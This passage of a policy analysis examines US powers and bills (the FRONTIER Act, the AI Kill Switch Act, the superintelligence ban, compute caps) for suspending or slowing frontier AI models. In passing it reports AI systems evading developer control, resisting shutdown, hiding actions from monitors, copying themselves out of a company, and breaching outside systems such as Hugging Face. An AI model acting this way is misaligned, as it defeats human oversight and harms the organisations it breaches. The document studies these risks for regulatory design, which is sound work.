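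Hegseth based his formal decisions of 3 March on two similarly worded statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Anthropic didn't fit this definition. The judge pointed out that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. She also found nothing in the statute that allowed Hegseth to cut the company off from contractors' unrelated business.

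The other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under this wording. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought that "manipulate", like the words around it, covered only subversive or deceptive conduct. Her reading seems more natural to me than one that treats ordinary product design as a security risk.

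 The majority's reading would cover every major developer, since all of them train their models to refuse some requests.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

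Using procurement powers against a developer costs it money but doesn't stop its models. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, but it still released Fable 5 to the public three months later. The government could also use its buying power to promote safety, for example by purchasing only models that an outside evaluator has tested. This would mainly influence companies that want federal contracts.

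### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In 2023 the FTC used this power against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed to stop using such systems for five years and to delete the images and the algorithms it had built from them.

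An FTC order to delete a model would go further than anything Commerce did in June. But the FTC would first have to show likely injury to consumers and weigh it against the benefits of a product that millions of people use. That is much easier when a product has already hurt its customers than when experts disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A contested case can also take years, although the FTC can ask a court for a preliminary injunction in the meantime.

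The commission would also have to be willing to act. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, after Trump's AI Action Plan called for a review of orders that burden AI innovation.

### The powers compared

| Power | What it reaches | Finding it needs | How long it lasts | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Exports and foreign nationals' access; remote use is in dispute | On the grounds used in June, an emerging technology essential to national security, or an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use | Until Commerce withdraws the control | Courts, mainly on whether Commerce exceeded the statute or the Constitution |
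| IEEPA | Transactions with a foreign interest, except informational materials | A national emergency over a largely foreign threat | One year, renewable | Courts; Congress can end the emergency, subject to a veto |
| Defense Production Act | Defense orders, allocation of materials, company information | A national defense need, plus scarcity before controlling a civilian market | As long as the order stands and Congress keeps renewing the act | Courts |
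| Procurement (41 U.S.C. § 4713) | Federal purchases and contractors' work on federal contracts | A supply chain risk that less intrusive measures can't reasonably address | Until the agency lifts the exclusion | D.C. Circuit |
| FTC Act | Unfair business practices | Likely substantial injury to consumers that benefits don't outweigh | Often 20 years for a final order | Federal appeals courts |

### One model at a time

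These powers work best against a specific product from one company. Lutnick needed only a letter, two model names and a claim about who might misuse them. To set a general pace for AI development, he would have to decide which developers the limit covers, how to measure their progress and how much to allow. These statutes don't specify any of this, and an industry-wide rule would normally require a much longer process.

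The powers also mostly limit access to finished models, which does little to slow the development of new ones. Under the June letter, Anthropic's American staff could have kept using Mythos 5 to help build its successor while customers had no access. If Commerce sent a similar letter after every launch, the public would get new models later, but the companies' internal models could keep improving at nearly the same speed.

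Officials could still slow releases across the industry by making companies afraid of receiving a letter. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward under a voluntary framework. Kessler replied that developers have now seen that BIS can restrict who gets their models, S&P Global reported. The length of any delay would then depend on private negotiations, and a well-connected company might get a shorter one.

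### The lack of published criteria

Critics of the June suspension object that nobody outside the government knows what standard Anthropic failed to meet. The four House members asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. Anthropic argued that treating a narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall would stop essentially every new release, because no company can make its safeguards perfect. The company supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent statutory process.

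Secret criteria also make it hard to tell a safety decision from retaliation. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months when Lutnick sent his letter, and in August a federal judge found that the Pentagon had illegally retaliated against the company. The D.C. Circuit later treated the separate case before it as only a contract dispute. The government's request to OpenAI is some evidence that officials were worried about cyber capabilities in general, but published criteria would have let people check this by comparing how the two companies' models performed.

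There are reasons to leave officials some discretion. A detailed public standard could show attackers which weaknesses the government worries about and might be out of date within months. Kessler told the hearing that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security," though he expected the government to develop more rules on frontier releases.

Commerce could publish something useful without revealing much. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use an existing holding category in its control list to set out the technical parameters that concern it. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The current proposal would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the June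 jailbreak would score very low on the first measure because weaker models could already do the same things. Because the companies writing the scale would also have to follow it, Commerce would need to test it independently before relying on it. A clause in the FRONTIER Act would instead make the act's own emergency procedure exclusive.

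## How would the proposed powers to block or suspend a model work?

Several proposals in Congress would create a power specifically for stopping an AI model, and the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed version. Section 8 of this House bill would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders, which could cover a model's development and internal use as well as its deployment. An order could restrict a model without shutting it down entirely, for example by barring one group of customers from using it or forbidding its release until the developer had a particular safeguard in place.

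Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It went that day to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined AI package could reach the House floor in December. Trahan has since begun to rewrite the bill. She released an outline on 19 November, but no new text had followed a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lau and colleagues relay a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The details of section 8 could still change, since sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't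 passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The bill's threshold of more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in property damage applies to a single incident in which the model does one of three things. It could help someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon by providing assistance that isn't publicly available. It could act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or a user.

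The single-incident rule leaves out harm that builds up slowly. If a model helped thousands of fraudsters steal $2 billion over a year in separate small thefts, the Secretary couldn't use section 8 against it. The bill also doesn't count losses in the value of shares as property damage, so a stock market crash would not count on its own.

The definition has three exclusions. One covers lawful activity of the federal government, so the Pentagon's lawful use of a model in a war could not trigger an order. Another covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The last covers information that anyone could get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook.

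That last exclusion would have mattered in June 2026, when Anthropic argued that rival models could write the same exploit as Fable 5. Under the exclusion, a developer can't excuse its model by pointing to another company's chatbot. But the developer could try the same argument elsewhere in the definition, because help with a weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available," and help from a free chatbot is arguably publicly available. The bill doesn't settle whether that argument would succeed, and if it did, each dangerous release would make the next one harder to restrict.

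The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk." Under the bill, a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material, so on a literal reading the Secretary would only need to find that such a risk exists now, even if the disaster might be a year away. A developer would surely argue in court that Congress included the word "imminent" for a reason, and that in everyday speech an imminent danger is one that is about to cause harm. The two readings would give the Secretary very different powers, and Congress could resolve the ambiguity by adding a sentence to the bill.

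### How an order would work

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent. The developer would normally get notice first and a chance to fix the problem and be heard. The Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why there was no time for it. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and last at most 45 days. The Secretary could not issue another one against the same conduct unless the facts were materially different.

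To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. The order requires a written finding that states its factual basis and the main reasons for it. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must also include a technical assessment that applies them. Section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to publish any methods, so a Secretary who never did would not have to write the assessment. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but every renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.

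Every order must describe the conduct that creates the risk and state the conditions for lifting the order. If the developer could remove the danger by changing something, the order must describe the change. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had none of this. The Secretary must rescind an order once the developer meets the stated conditions or the risk has passed, and must respond within 14 days to a developer's request to rescind it.

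Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions of the suspended model, as well as later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. A company therefore couldn't give the model a little more training and release it under another name. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them.

A developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must give the developer the information behind the order and carries the burden of proof, but only has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but federal contracting rules use it to mean information sufficient to support a reasonable belief, which is a fairly low bar. The Secretary can also choose the hearing officer, so the department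 that issued the order would be judging it.

No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., could then set the final order aside if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or unlawful. Judges applying this standard ask whether the official considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons, rather than deciding for themselves whether the model is dangerous. The order would stay in force during the lawsuit unless the judge suspended it.

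### An example, from day 0

Suppose an independent verification organization (IVO) assessing one of the largest developers concludes that the developer's newest model could disable hospital networks in several states, and that the safeguards don't reliably prevent this. The IVO must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The timeline below assumes that the Secretary acts at once without giving notice, and that the developer waits until the deadline to request a hearing.

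| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO determines that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| 3 | The IVO refers the matter; the Secretary serves a provisional order, and the model goes off |
| 6 | Deadline for sending the order to four congressional committees |
| 13 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing, which it does |
| 43 | Last day for the Secretary to rule; the Secretary upholds the order, issues a final one, and the developer sues |
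| 53 | Deadline for the court to set a schedule for the case |
| 133 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

The developer would wait 40 days before a judge could consider an ordinary challenge. The developer could shorten the wait by requesting the hearing on day 3, which would require the Secretary to rule by day 33. The Secretary would also have a good reason to rule on time, because the provisional order would expire if there were no ruling by day 48. The Secretary could not then replace it with a final order or issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

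The process is weakest at day 3, because the bill gives the Secretary no deadline for acting on a referral and no duty to act at all. The bill also sets no length for the notice period, so a Secretary who gave the developer notice first could take weeks, and the model could stay in use in the meantime.

A developer that ignored the order could face the maximum fine of $10 million a day. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion, or about $178 million a day. For a company of that size, the fine would be less than 6 percent of daily revenue. From day 3 to day 43, the fines would total $400 million, while revenue would total about $7.1 billion. One model wouldn't earn all of that, and revenue isn't profit, but a flagship model could easily bring in more than $10 million a day. The government might be able to raise the fine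 by claiming several violations on the same day.

The government could also get an injunction more easily than usual. If the Attorney General showed that someone had violated an order or was about to, the court would have to order compliance, without the usual proof of irreparable harm. The developer couldn't challenge the validity of a final order in that proceeding. Willful violations would be crimes, with up to 10 years in prison and fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anyone who willfully directed a violation would also be liable, so a chief executive who told staff to keep the model running could go to prison.

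### Would the exclusivity clause bar another June suspension?

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Any such action outside section 8 would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately in the Washington district court. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a July 2026 post from the Canary Institute, suggests that Congress is trying to take back some control from the executive branch. It also points out that in a real emergency the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA and perhaps the Pentagon would all respond, and the bill doesn't explain how they should coordinate with Commerce.

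The clause probably would not reliably prevent a repeat of the June action. Whether it applies depends on the reason for the action, and Lutnick relied on export-control grounds without claiming an imminent catastrophic risk. A later Secretary could send the same letter, give the same reasons, and argue that section 8 did not apply.

A developer could reasonably reply that the clause also covers actions that rest "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, so a court could look past the stated reason. The June controls ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier, which suggests that officials were worried about more than who the customers were. The developer would need to show only that officials acted because they thought its model was dangerous, and could do so without conceding that it was.

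Even then, the clause protects developers least when the alleged danger is small. An official who claimed that a model could kill thousands would have to use section 8, with its deadlines and hearing, but one who claimed only that it could cause $50 million in damage could still try export controls, because that damage is below the catastrophic threshold. Congress could extend the clause to every safety-based restriction on a model, but it would need an exception for ordinary export controls, such as those that stop a company from sending weights to a foreign military.

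### Four other designs

Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which its representatives took to legislators in October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays Politico's account of it. The harm thresholds match those of the FRONTIER Act, but the list of causes is shorter: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. The main difference is that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency or officer could suspend its development, deployment or internal use.

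Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design after what happened in June. The company would get a hearing before an independent judge while its model was still running. Depending on the wording, the draft might also prevent a repeat of June better than the FRONTIER Act would, because the reported ban on other suspensions applies whatever the official's reason. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, though they might need longer if the evidence was classified or very technical. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

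Senate negotiators have been working on a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge a block in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government should have. Two of the three senators leading the talks, John Thune and Ted Cruz, are Republicans who will lose their posts as majority leader and committee chair in January. The third, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, wants any agreement to require developers to verify and test models with government experts.

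Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. As introduced, the bill would set up a testing program in the Energy Department. A developer could not release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless it took part and gave the department the information it asked for. Violations would carry fines of at least $1 million a day. The rule would apply even if the government had not noticed a danger, which is a big advantage over an emergency power. However, the bill would not require a model to pass the tests, so a developer that cooperated fully could still release a model with terrible results unless officials had some other power to stop it.

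The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, addresses whether developers are able to shut their models down, which the FRONTIER Act leaves open. Companies would have to remain able to stop a model from running, cut off users and suspend particular accounts, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. The press release *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) says this power covers systems that "can cause catastrophic harm," but under the bill's text the Secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred."

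The list of incidents is broad, though. It includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. A model could also cause an incident without hurting anyone, by interfering with an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that its developer and operator did not intend. Read literally, the last item could cover fairly trivial misbehavior. The bill does require a proportionate response, which could be as mild as suspending one account.

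The order would have no expiry date. The company could petition the Secretary within 48 hours, and the petition would fail automatically if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The fine for defying an order could reach $20 million a day, which is twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum but only about 11 percent of the revenue in the example above.

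The bill covers a system only if it cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, the company offers it to third parties, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A model released this year earned nothing last year, so the newest models could be exempt unless the Department of Homeland Security treated them as versions of an older product. The department could revise these definitions by rule.

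Another gap is that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that only the developer uses, while the breach at Hugging Face began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast notes. The bill's text is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, which may explain the poor fit. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) nevertheless reports concerns that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to the breach. The bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats have just elected caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.

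| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Duration | Review | Training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | Department hearing; district court after the final order | Both |
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk from one of three causes | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Not reported | A judge decides before any suspension | Use covered; training unclear |
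| Senate draft | Government judges a model unsafe | Undecided | Undecided | Federal court | Reports mention only release |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Release without taking part in federal testing | Energy Department runs the tests | Until the developer complies | Ordinary court review | Release only |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | No limit stated | Petition to the Secretary; D.C. Circuit | Training not named; systems used only internally excluded |

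### Too late, or too much power?

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent." The criticism is fair because the bill doesn't itself require developers to carry out the fixes an IVO recommends, although later regulations might. A developer only has to describe, within 14 days, what it has done or intends to do. It could therefore receive several bad reports in a row and face mainly the embarrassment of having to publish a redacted version of each regular report.

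The Secretary also might not be warned about a dangerous model. Only IVOs have a duty to refer one to the Secretary, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that roughly five companies are large enough to need an IVO. A smaller frontier developer would have to report serious incidents to the new Under Secretary, but no one would have to pass those reports on to the Secretary. Before an IVO has to refer a model, it must also conclude that the developer's precautions are inadequate, which under the bill means that the model's benefits don't outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO that saw an imminent risk but expected larger benefits from the model would have no duty to refer it.

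Timing matters most for dangers that an order can't undo. Once someone has stolen the weights, or a model has copied itself outside the company, suspending the developer's own use does little. The Secretary would need to act when tests first showed that the model could do these things. The literal reading of "imminent" would allow that, but the everyday reading might not. Among the other proposals, this problem is worst under the AI Kill Switch Act when the first incident is also the disaster. However, the Act's list of warning signs could allow earlier action against a model that had only resisted a shutdown.

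The opposite worry is that one official would hold too much of the power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that the AI Kill Switch Act was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency. He also expects companies to aim for the government's minimum standard when they might otherwise compete on safety. His concern about misuse applies to the FRONTIER Act as well. The Secretary of Commerce would issue the order, appoint the Under Secretary who advises on it, choose the hearing officer and rule on requests to lift it. The Under Secretary would not need Senate confirmation and couldn't veto an order.

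Forty-five days is also a long time in this industry. The June suspension lasted less than three weeks, so a Secretary could use a provisional order to do everything Lutnick did, before any court could judge whether the evidence was good enough. The public might not learn the official reasons, because the bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones.

Section 8 should be compared with export controls, which officials can already use with no hearing and little court review. It would give a developer written criteria for restoring its model, access to the government's evidence and a deadline for each step. This would limit the executive branch more than existing law does, unless officials could avoid Section 8 by giving a different reason for their action.

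The two objections concern different parts of the bill, so Congress could address both. It could let the Under Secretary order specific fixes as soon as an IVO found a serious weakness, without waiting for the risk to become imminent. For a full shutdown, it could let the Secretary act alone for a few days and then require a judge's approval. This would keep the main strength of Anthropic's draft, court approval, without making the government wait for a court in an emergency. A judge would add some delay and might know little about AI, but judges already rule on urgent requests in other technical fields.

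Neither change would help if the Secretary ignored a referral, perhaps because the company was politically well connected. Congressional committees would receive a copy of every order, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to tell them about referrals that led to no order. State attorneys general who opted in could also receive the referrals. They couldn't suspend the model under section 8, but they could ask why the Secretary hadn't done so.

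## Could a law slow training itself?

Blocking a model's release doesn't stop its developer from using it. If officials delay the release of a finished model from January to July, the company may have used it to train a successor by then, and the public would get a model the company had already surpassed. The developer would still lose sales that help pay for data centers, and it couldn't learn from how customers use the model. A company with patient investors could probably withstand both losses.

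The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, mostly leaves internal use of a model to its developer. An emergency order could stop internal use of a particular model. Otherwise, the bill only requires a large developer's published framework to explain how the company decides whether to use a new model internally. The company sets the risk thresholds and makes the decision. The bill's definition of deployment excludes giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it, so outside contractors could also work on the model before release.

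To slow training directly, a law has to limit something earlier in the process. Legislators have proposed limits on the compute used to train a model, what the model can do, and how much AI research AI systems may do themselves.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Press accounts of this bill's definition of superintelligence differ partly because the sponsors narrowed it shortly before introducing the bill. The Sanders and Casar summary of 3 September used a "match or exceed" test and also covered systems that someone could easily modify to pass it. The sponsors' release of 23 September, republished in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains," or one that could destroy or disempower humanity.

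No standard test measures whether a system exceeds people in most domains. The new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to decide which domains to count, and whether to compare the system with an average person or an expert. A developer could technically comply by building a system that was superhuman at programming, mathematics and running experiments but mediocre at everything else. Such a system might be ideal for building more powerful AI. The other half of the definition could still cover it, but only if the department could show, without a live test, that the system was able to disempower humanity.

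The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics." Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists helping design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without authorization, and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. The law firm presents these three abilities as part of the definition of superintelligence, but they look more like precursors.

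This list could matter much more than the ban on superintelligence, because existing models can already do some of the things on it. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* recounts how OpenAI's models compromised Hugging Face and how Claude models got into the systems of three organizations. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says that the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. That seems right for weaker ones, but read literally, the bill could prohibit several flagship models. The department would have to decide how much help with a weapon is too much, and whether a model that has learned to refuse such requests still has the ability, which developers would surely deny.

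The pause on development uses a simpler measure, 10^25 operations of training compute. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the pause would start immediately and end when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Both conditions depend on the government rather than on any test of whether AI has become safer. An administration could prolong the pause by leaving posts vacant, or cut it short by hiring quickly and publishing undemanding rules. Even an administration acting in good faith could take years to fill every post, given that CAISI, the far smaller testing center now called CAISSI, couldn't keep a director for more than three months in 2026.

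During the pause, a company could train as many models as it liked with 300 billion weights and 5.5 trillion tokens of training data, since each would take about 9.9 × 10^24 operations. It could test new training methods on them, build larger data sets, and apply what it had learned to a huge run on the day the pause ended. The Standard reports that the pause would also forbid companies to deploy unreleased systems. If "deploy" means giving outsiders access, as it does in the FRONTIER Act, a company could keep using a finished model internally.

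If a released model turned out to help with a dangerous task, its developer might need to retrain it, which the pause's ban on modifying covered systems would seem to forbid. The developer could still put a small new classifier in front of the model, as Anthropic did in June, because the classifier would be far below the threshold. Congress could also exempt changes meant only to remove a dangerous ability, but the department would then have to check that a supposed safety update didn't make the model more capable.

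### Licensing after the pause

Once the pause ended, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department, Stan reports. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public. The department could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide.

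Under this system the developer would make most of the measurements and the department would check them. The department could easily check the plan's compute, chips and security, but capability would be much harder to check because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it exists. A company could submit a modest plan in good faith and end up with an alarming model. It would then need approval to release the model, but the requirement, as reported, does not address internal use while approval is pending. The department's duty to monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" could fill that gap if inspectors worked inside the companies and could tell them to stop.

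The penalties might discourage developers from exploiting gaps like these. The "corporate death penalty" would force a company to dissolve, according to MeriTalk, and the government could also seize intellectual property and other assets linked to a violation. Individuals who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison, and others could be barred from the AI industry for 10 years. An engineer facing these penalties would probably ask the department whether a borderline training run was allowed before starting it.

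Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong." The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach," according to Roll Call. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants a pause and a ban to top her party's agenda on its first day in control of Congress. Even then, the bill would face Trump's veto.

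The older Hawley-Blumenthal bill would use compute to decide who must join a federal testing program. It would also require the Energy Department to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days and to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization," according to the text at congress.wiki. The bill would postpone the decision about limits on training until some test data was available, which is sensible if developers stay well short of a dangerous system in the meantime.

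### How a compute cap erodes

A law could bypass the department and forbid any training run above a fixed number of operations. A developer can calculate in advance how many operations a run will use, and an inspector can check that figure against chip records and electricity use. But the same number of operations produces a better model every year, as researchers find more efficient designs, better data and better ways to train.

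If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, then after t years a cap of C operations allows as much progress as

C × g^t

operations would have allowed at the start. This quantity is called effective compute. Nobody knows g precisely, and it depends on which tasks one measures, so the table shows two possible values. The last two columns show how low the cap would have to go to keep effective compute at 10^26.

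| Years after the cap | Effective compute, 3x a year | Effective compute, 6x a year | Cap needed, 3x a year | Cap needed, 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^26 | 36 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 27 × 10^26 | 216 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

Setting the threshold at 10^25 operations rather than 10^26 therefore gains less time than it seems to. If training efficiency improves 3x a year, a run of 10^25 operations would achieve as much after about 2.1 years as a run of 10^26 does today. At 6x a year, this would take about 1.3 years.

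A fixed cap would still slow development considerably. Suppose companies would otherwise increase their training compute fourfold every year while efficiency improved threefold. Effective compute would grow 12-fold a year without the cap and threefold with it. That is about 1.6 doublings a year instead of 3.6, so the cap would cut the rate by more than half. It might slow development somewhat more than that, because some improvements only help in very large runs and researchers couldn't test those. However, a cap on individual runs wouldn't limit how many experiments a company could do below it.

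To stop the erosion, the government would have to keep lowering the cap. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a new secretary would adjust the threshold every year, which would help if the secretary lowered it and the department had a decent estimate of g. If the department estimated 3x when the true figure was 6x, the effective compute allowed under the cap would still double every year. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Secretary propose a different definition by rule, but Congress would have to approve it, according to Congress Docket.

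The FRONTIER Act's threshold can only move up. Crossing its 10^26 line only brings duties such as reporting, so the line isn't a cap, but it erodes in the same way as one. The bill requires the Under Secretary to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances would usually be a reason to lower the threshold, but the review required at least every two years covers only whether an increase is warranted.

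There is a reasonable case for letting the threshold rise. As chips get cheaper, more companies will be able to afford 10^26 operations, and many of them will be well behind the frontier and pose little danger. Congress could keep allowing increases and also allow decreases, perhaps limiting how far the threshold could fall in a year so that companies could plan.

A developer could also reduce the number of operations it has to count. The FRONTIER Act includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it doesn't mention the compute used to generate training data with an older model. A company could use a lot of compute to generate excellent data, then train a new model on it while staying below the cap. It could also let a finished model use more compute before answering, which improves the answers without more training. A cap that ignored both methods would encourage developers to use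 them.

### Limiting the data centers

The data center moratorium bill would limit the supply of chips but would not restrict individual training runs. It covers facilities for large-scale AI work, as well as those above 20 megawatts with high-density computing and advanced cooling, according to BillTrack50, which tracks legislation. It would halt construction and upgrades until Congress passed laws on AI safety review, workers, community approval and the environment. According to a summary of the Senate bill, the Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each data center and could use inspections and subpoenas to check the data.

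Large buildings are much easier to count than arithmetic operations. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts including cooling and networking, a 20-megawatt site could run roughly 13,000 of them. At the speeds used earlier, these would take about seven months to do 10^26 operations, so the 20-megawatt threshold isn't absurdly low. But the moratorium wouldn't affect chips already installed, which developers could move from serving customers to training. American companies could also build abroad, though the bill would block exports of key AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. The moratorium would have a small effect at first and a larger one as companies ran out of data center capacity.

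### Limits on AI-run research

All of these measures would weaken faster if AI systems took over AI research, because those systems could raise g. If g rose from 3x to 6x, a cap would weaken as much in about 15 months as it otherwise would in two years. This is the main argument for limiting recursive self-improvement directly.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the Sanders and Casar bill, plans to go further on this point with a Human Control Over AI Act. Crowell & Moring cites news reports that it would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until a set of federal guardrails was in place. Employees of AI companies could face criminal penalties for deploying unauthorized systems or disabling technical safeguards. The bill would also make it a crime, called "crimes against humanity," to deploy models that destroy civilian populations. It was still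 a plan in mid-November, and the firm doesn't say who would decide whether a model was capable of recursive self-improvement.

That decision would be difficult because most real systems fall somewhere between an AI that completes a line of code, which speeds up AI research slightly, and one that chooses the experiments, runs them and trains its successor without help. A developer could split the work among several narrower models, none of which could build a successor alone. It could also have a person approve every step and claim that humans remained in charge, but a person who spent three seconds on each approval would be in charge only formally. A law about ability would also be stricter than a law about use, because it would ban a model that could do AI research even if the developer only let it answer tax questions.

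The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, would collect information about AI-run research but would not slow it. The Office of Rep. Whitesides says that CAISI would track how AI systems research and develop new models on their own, and that federal evaluators could request developers' internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI systems complete without human review, along with the methods behind them. Federal tests before release would also measure a model's ability to do AI research by itself. A government that wanted to limit AI-run research would need this information first.

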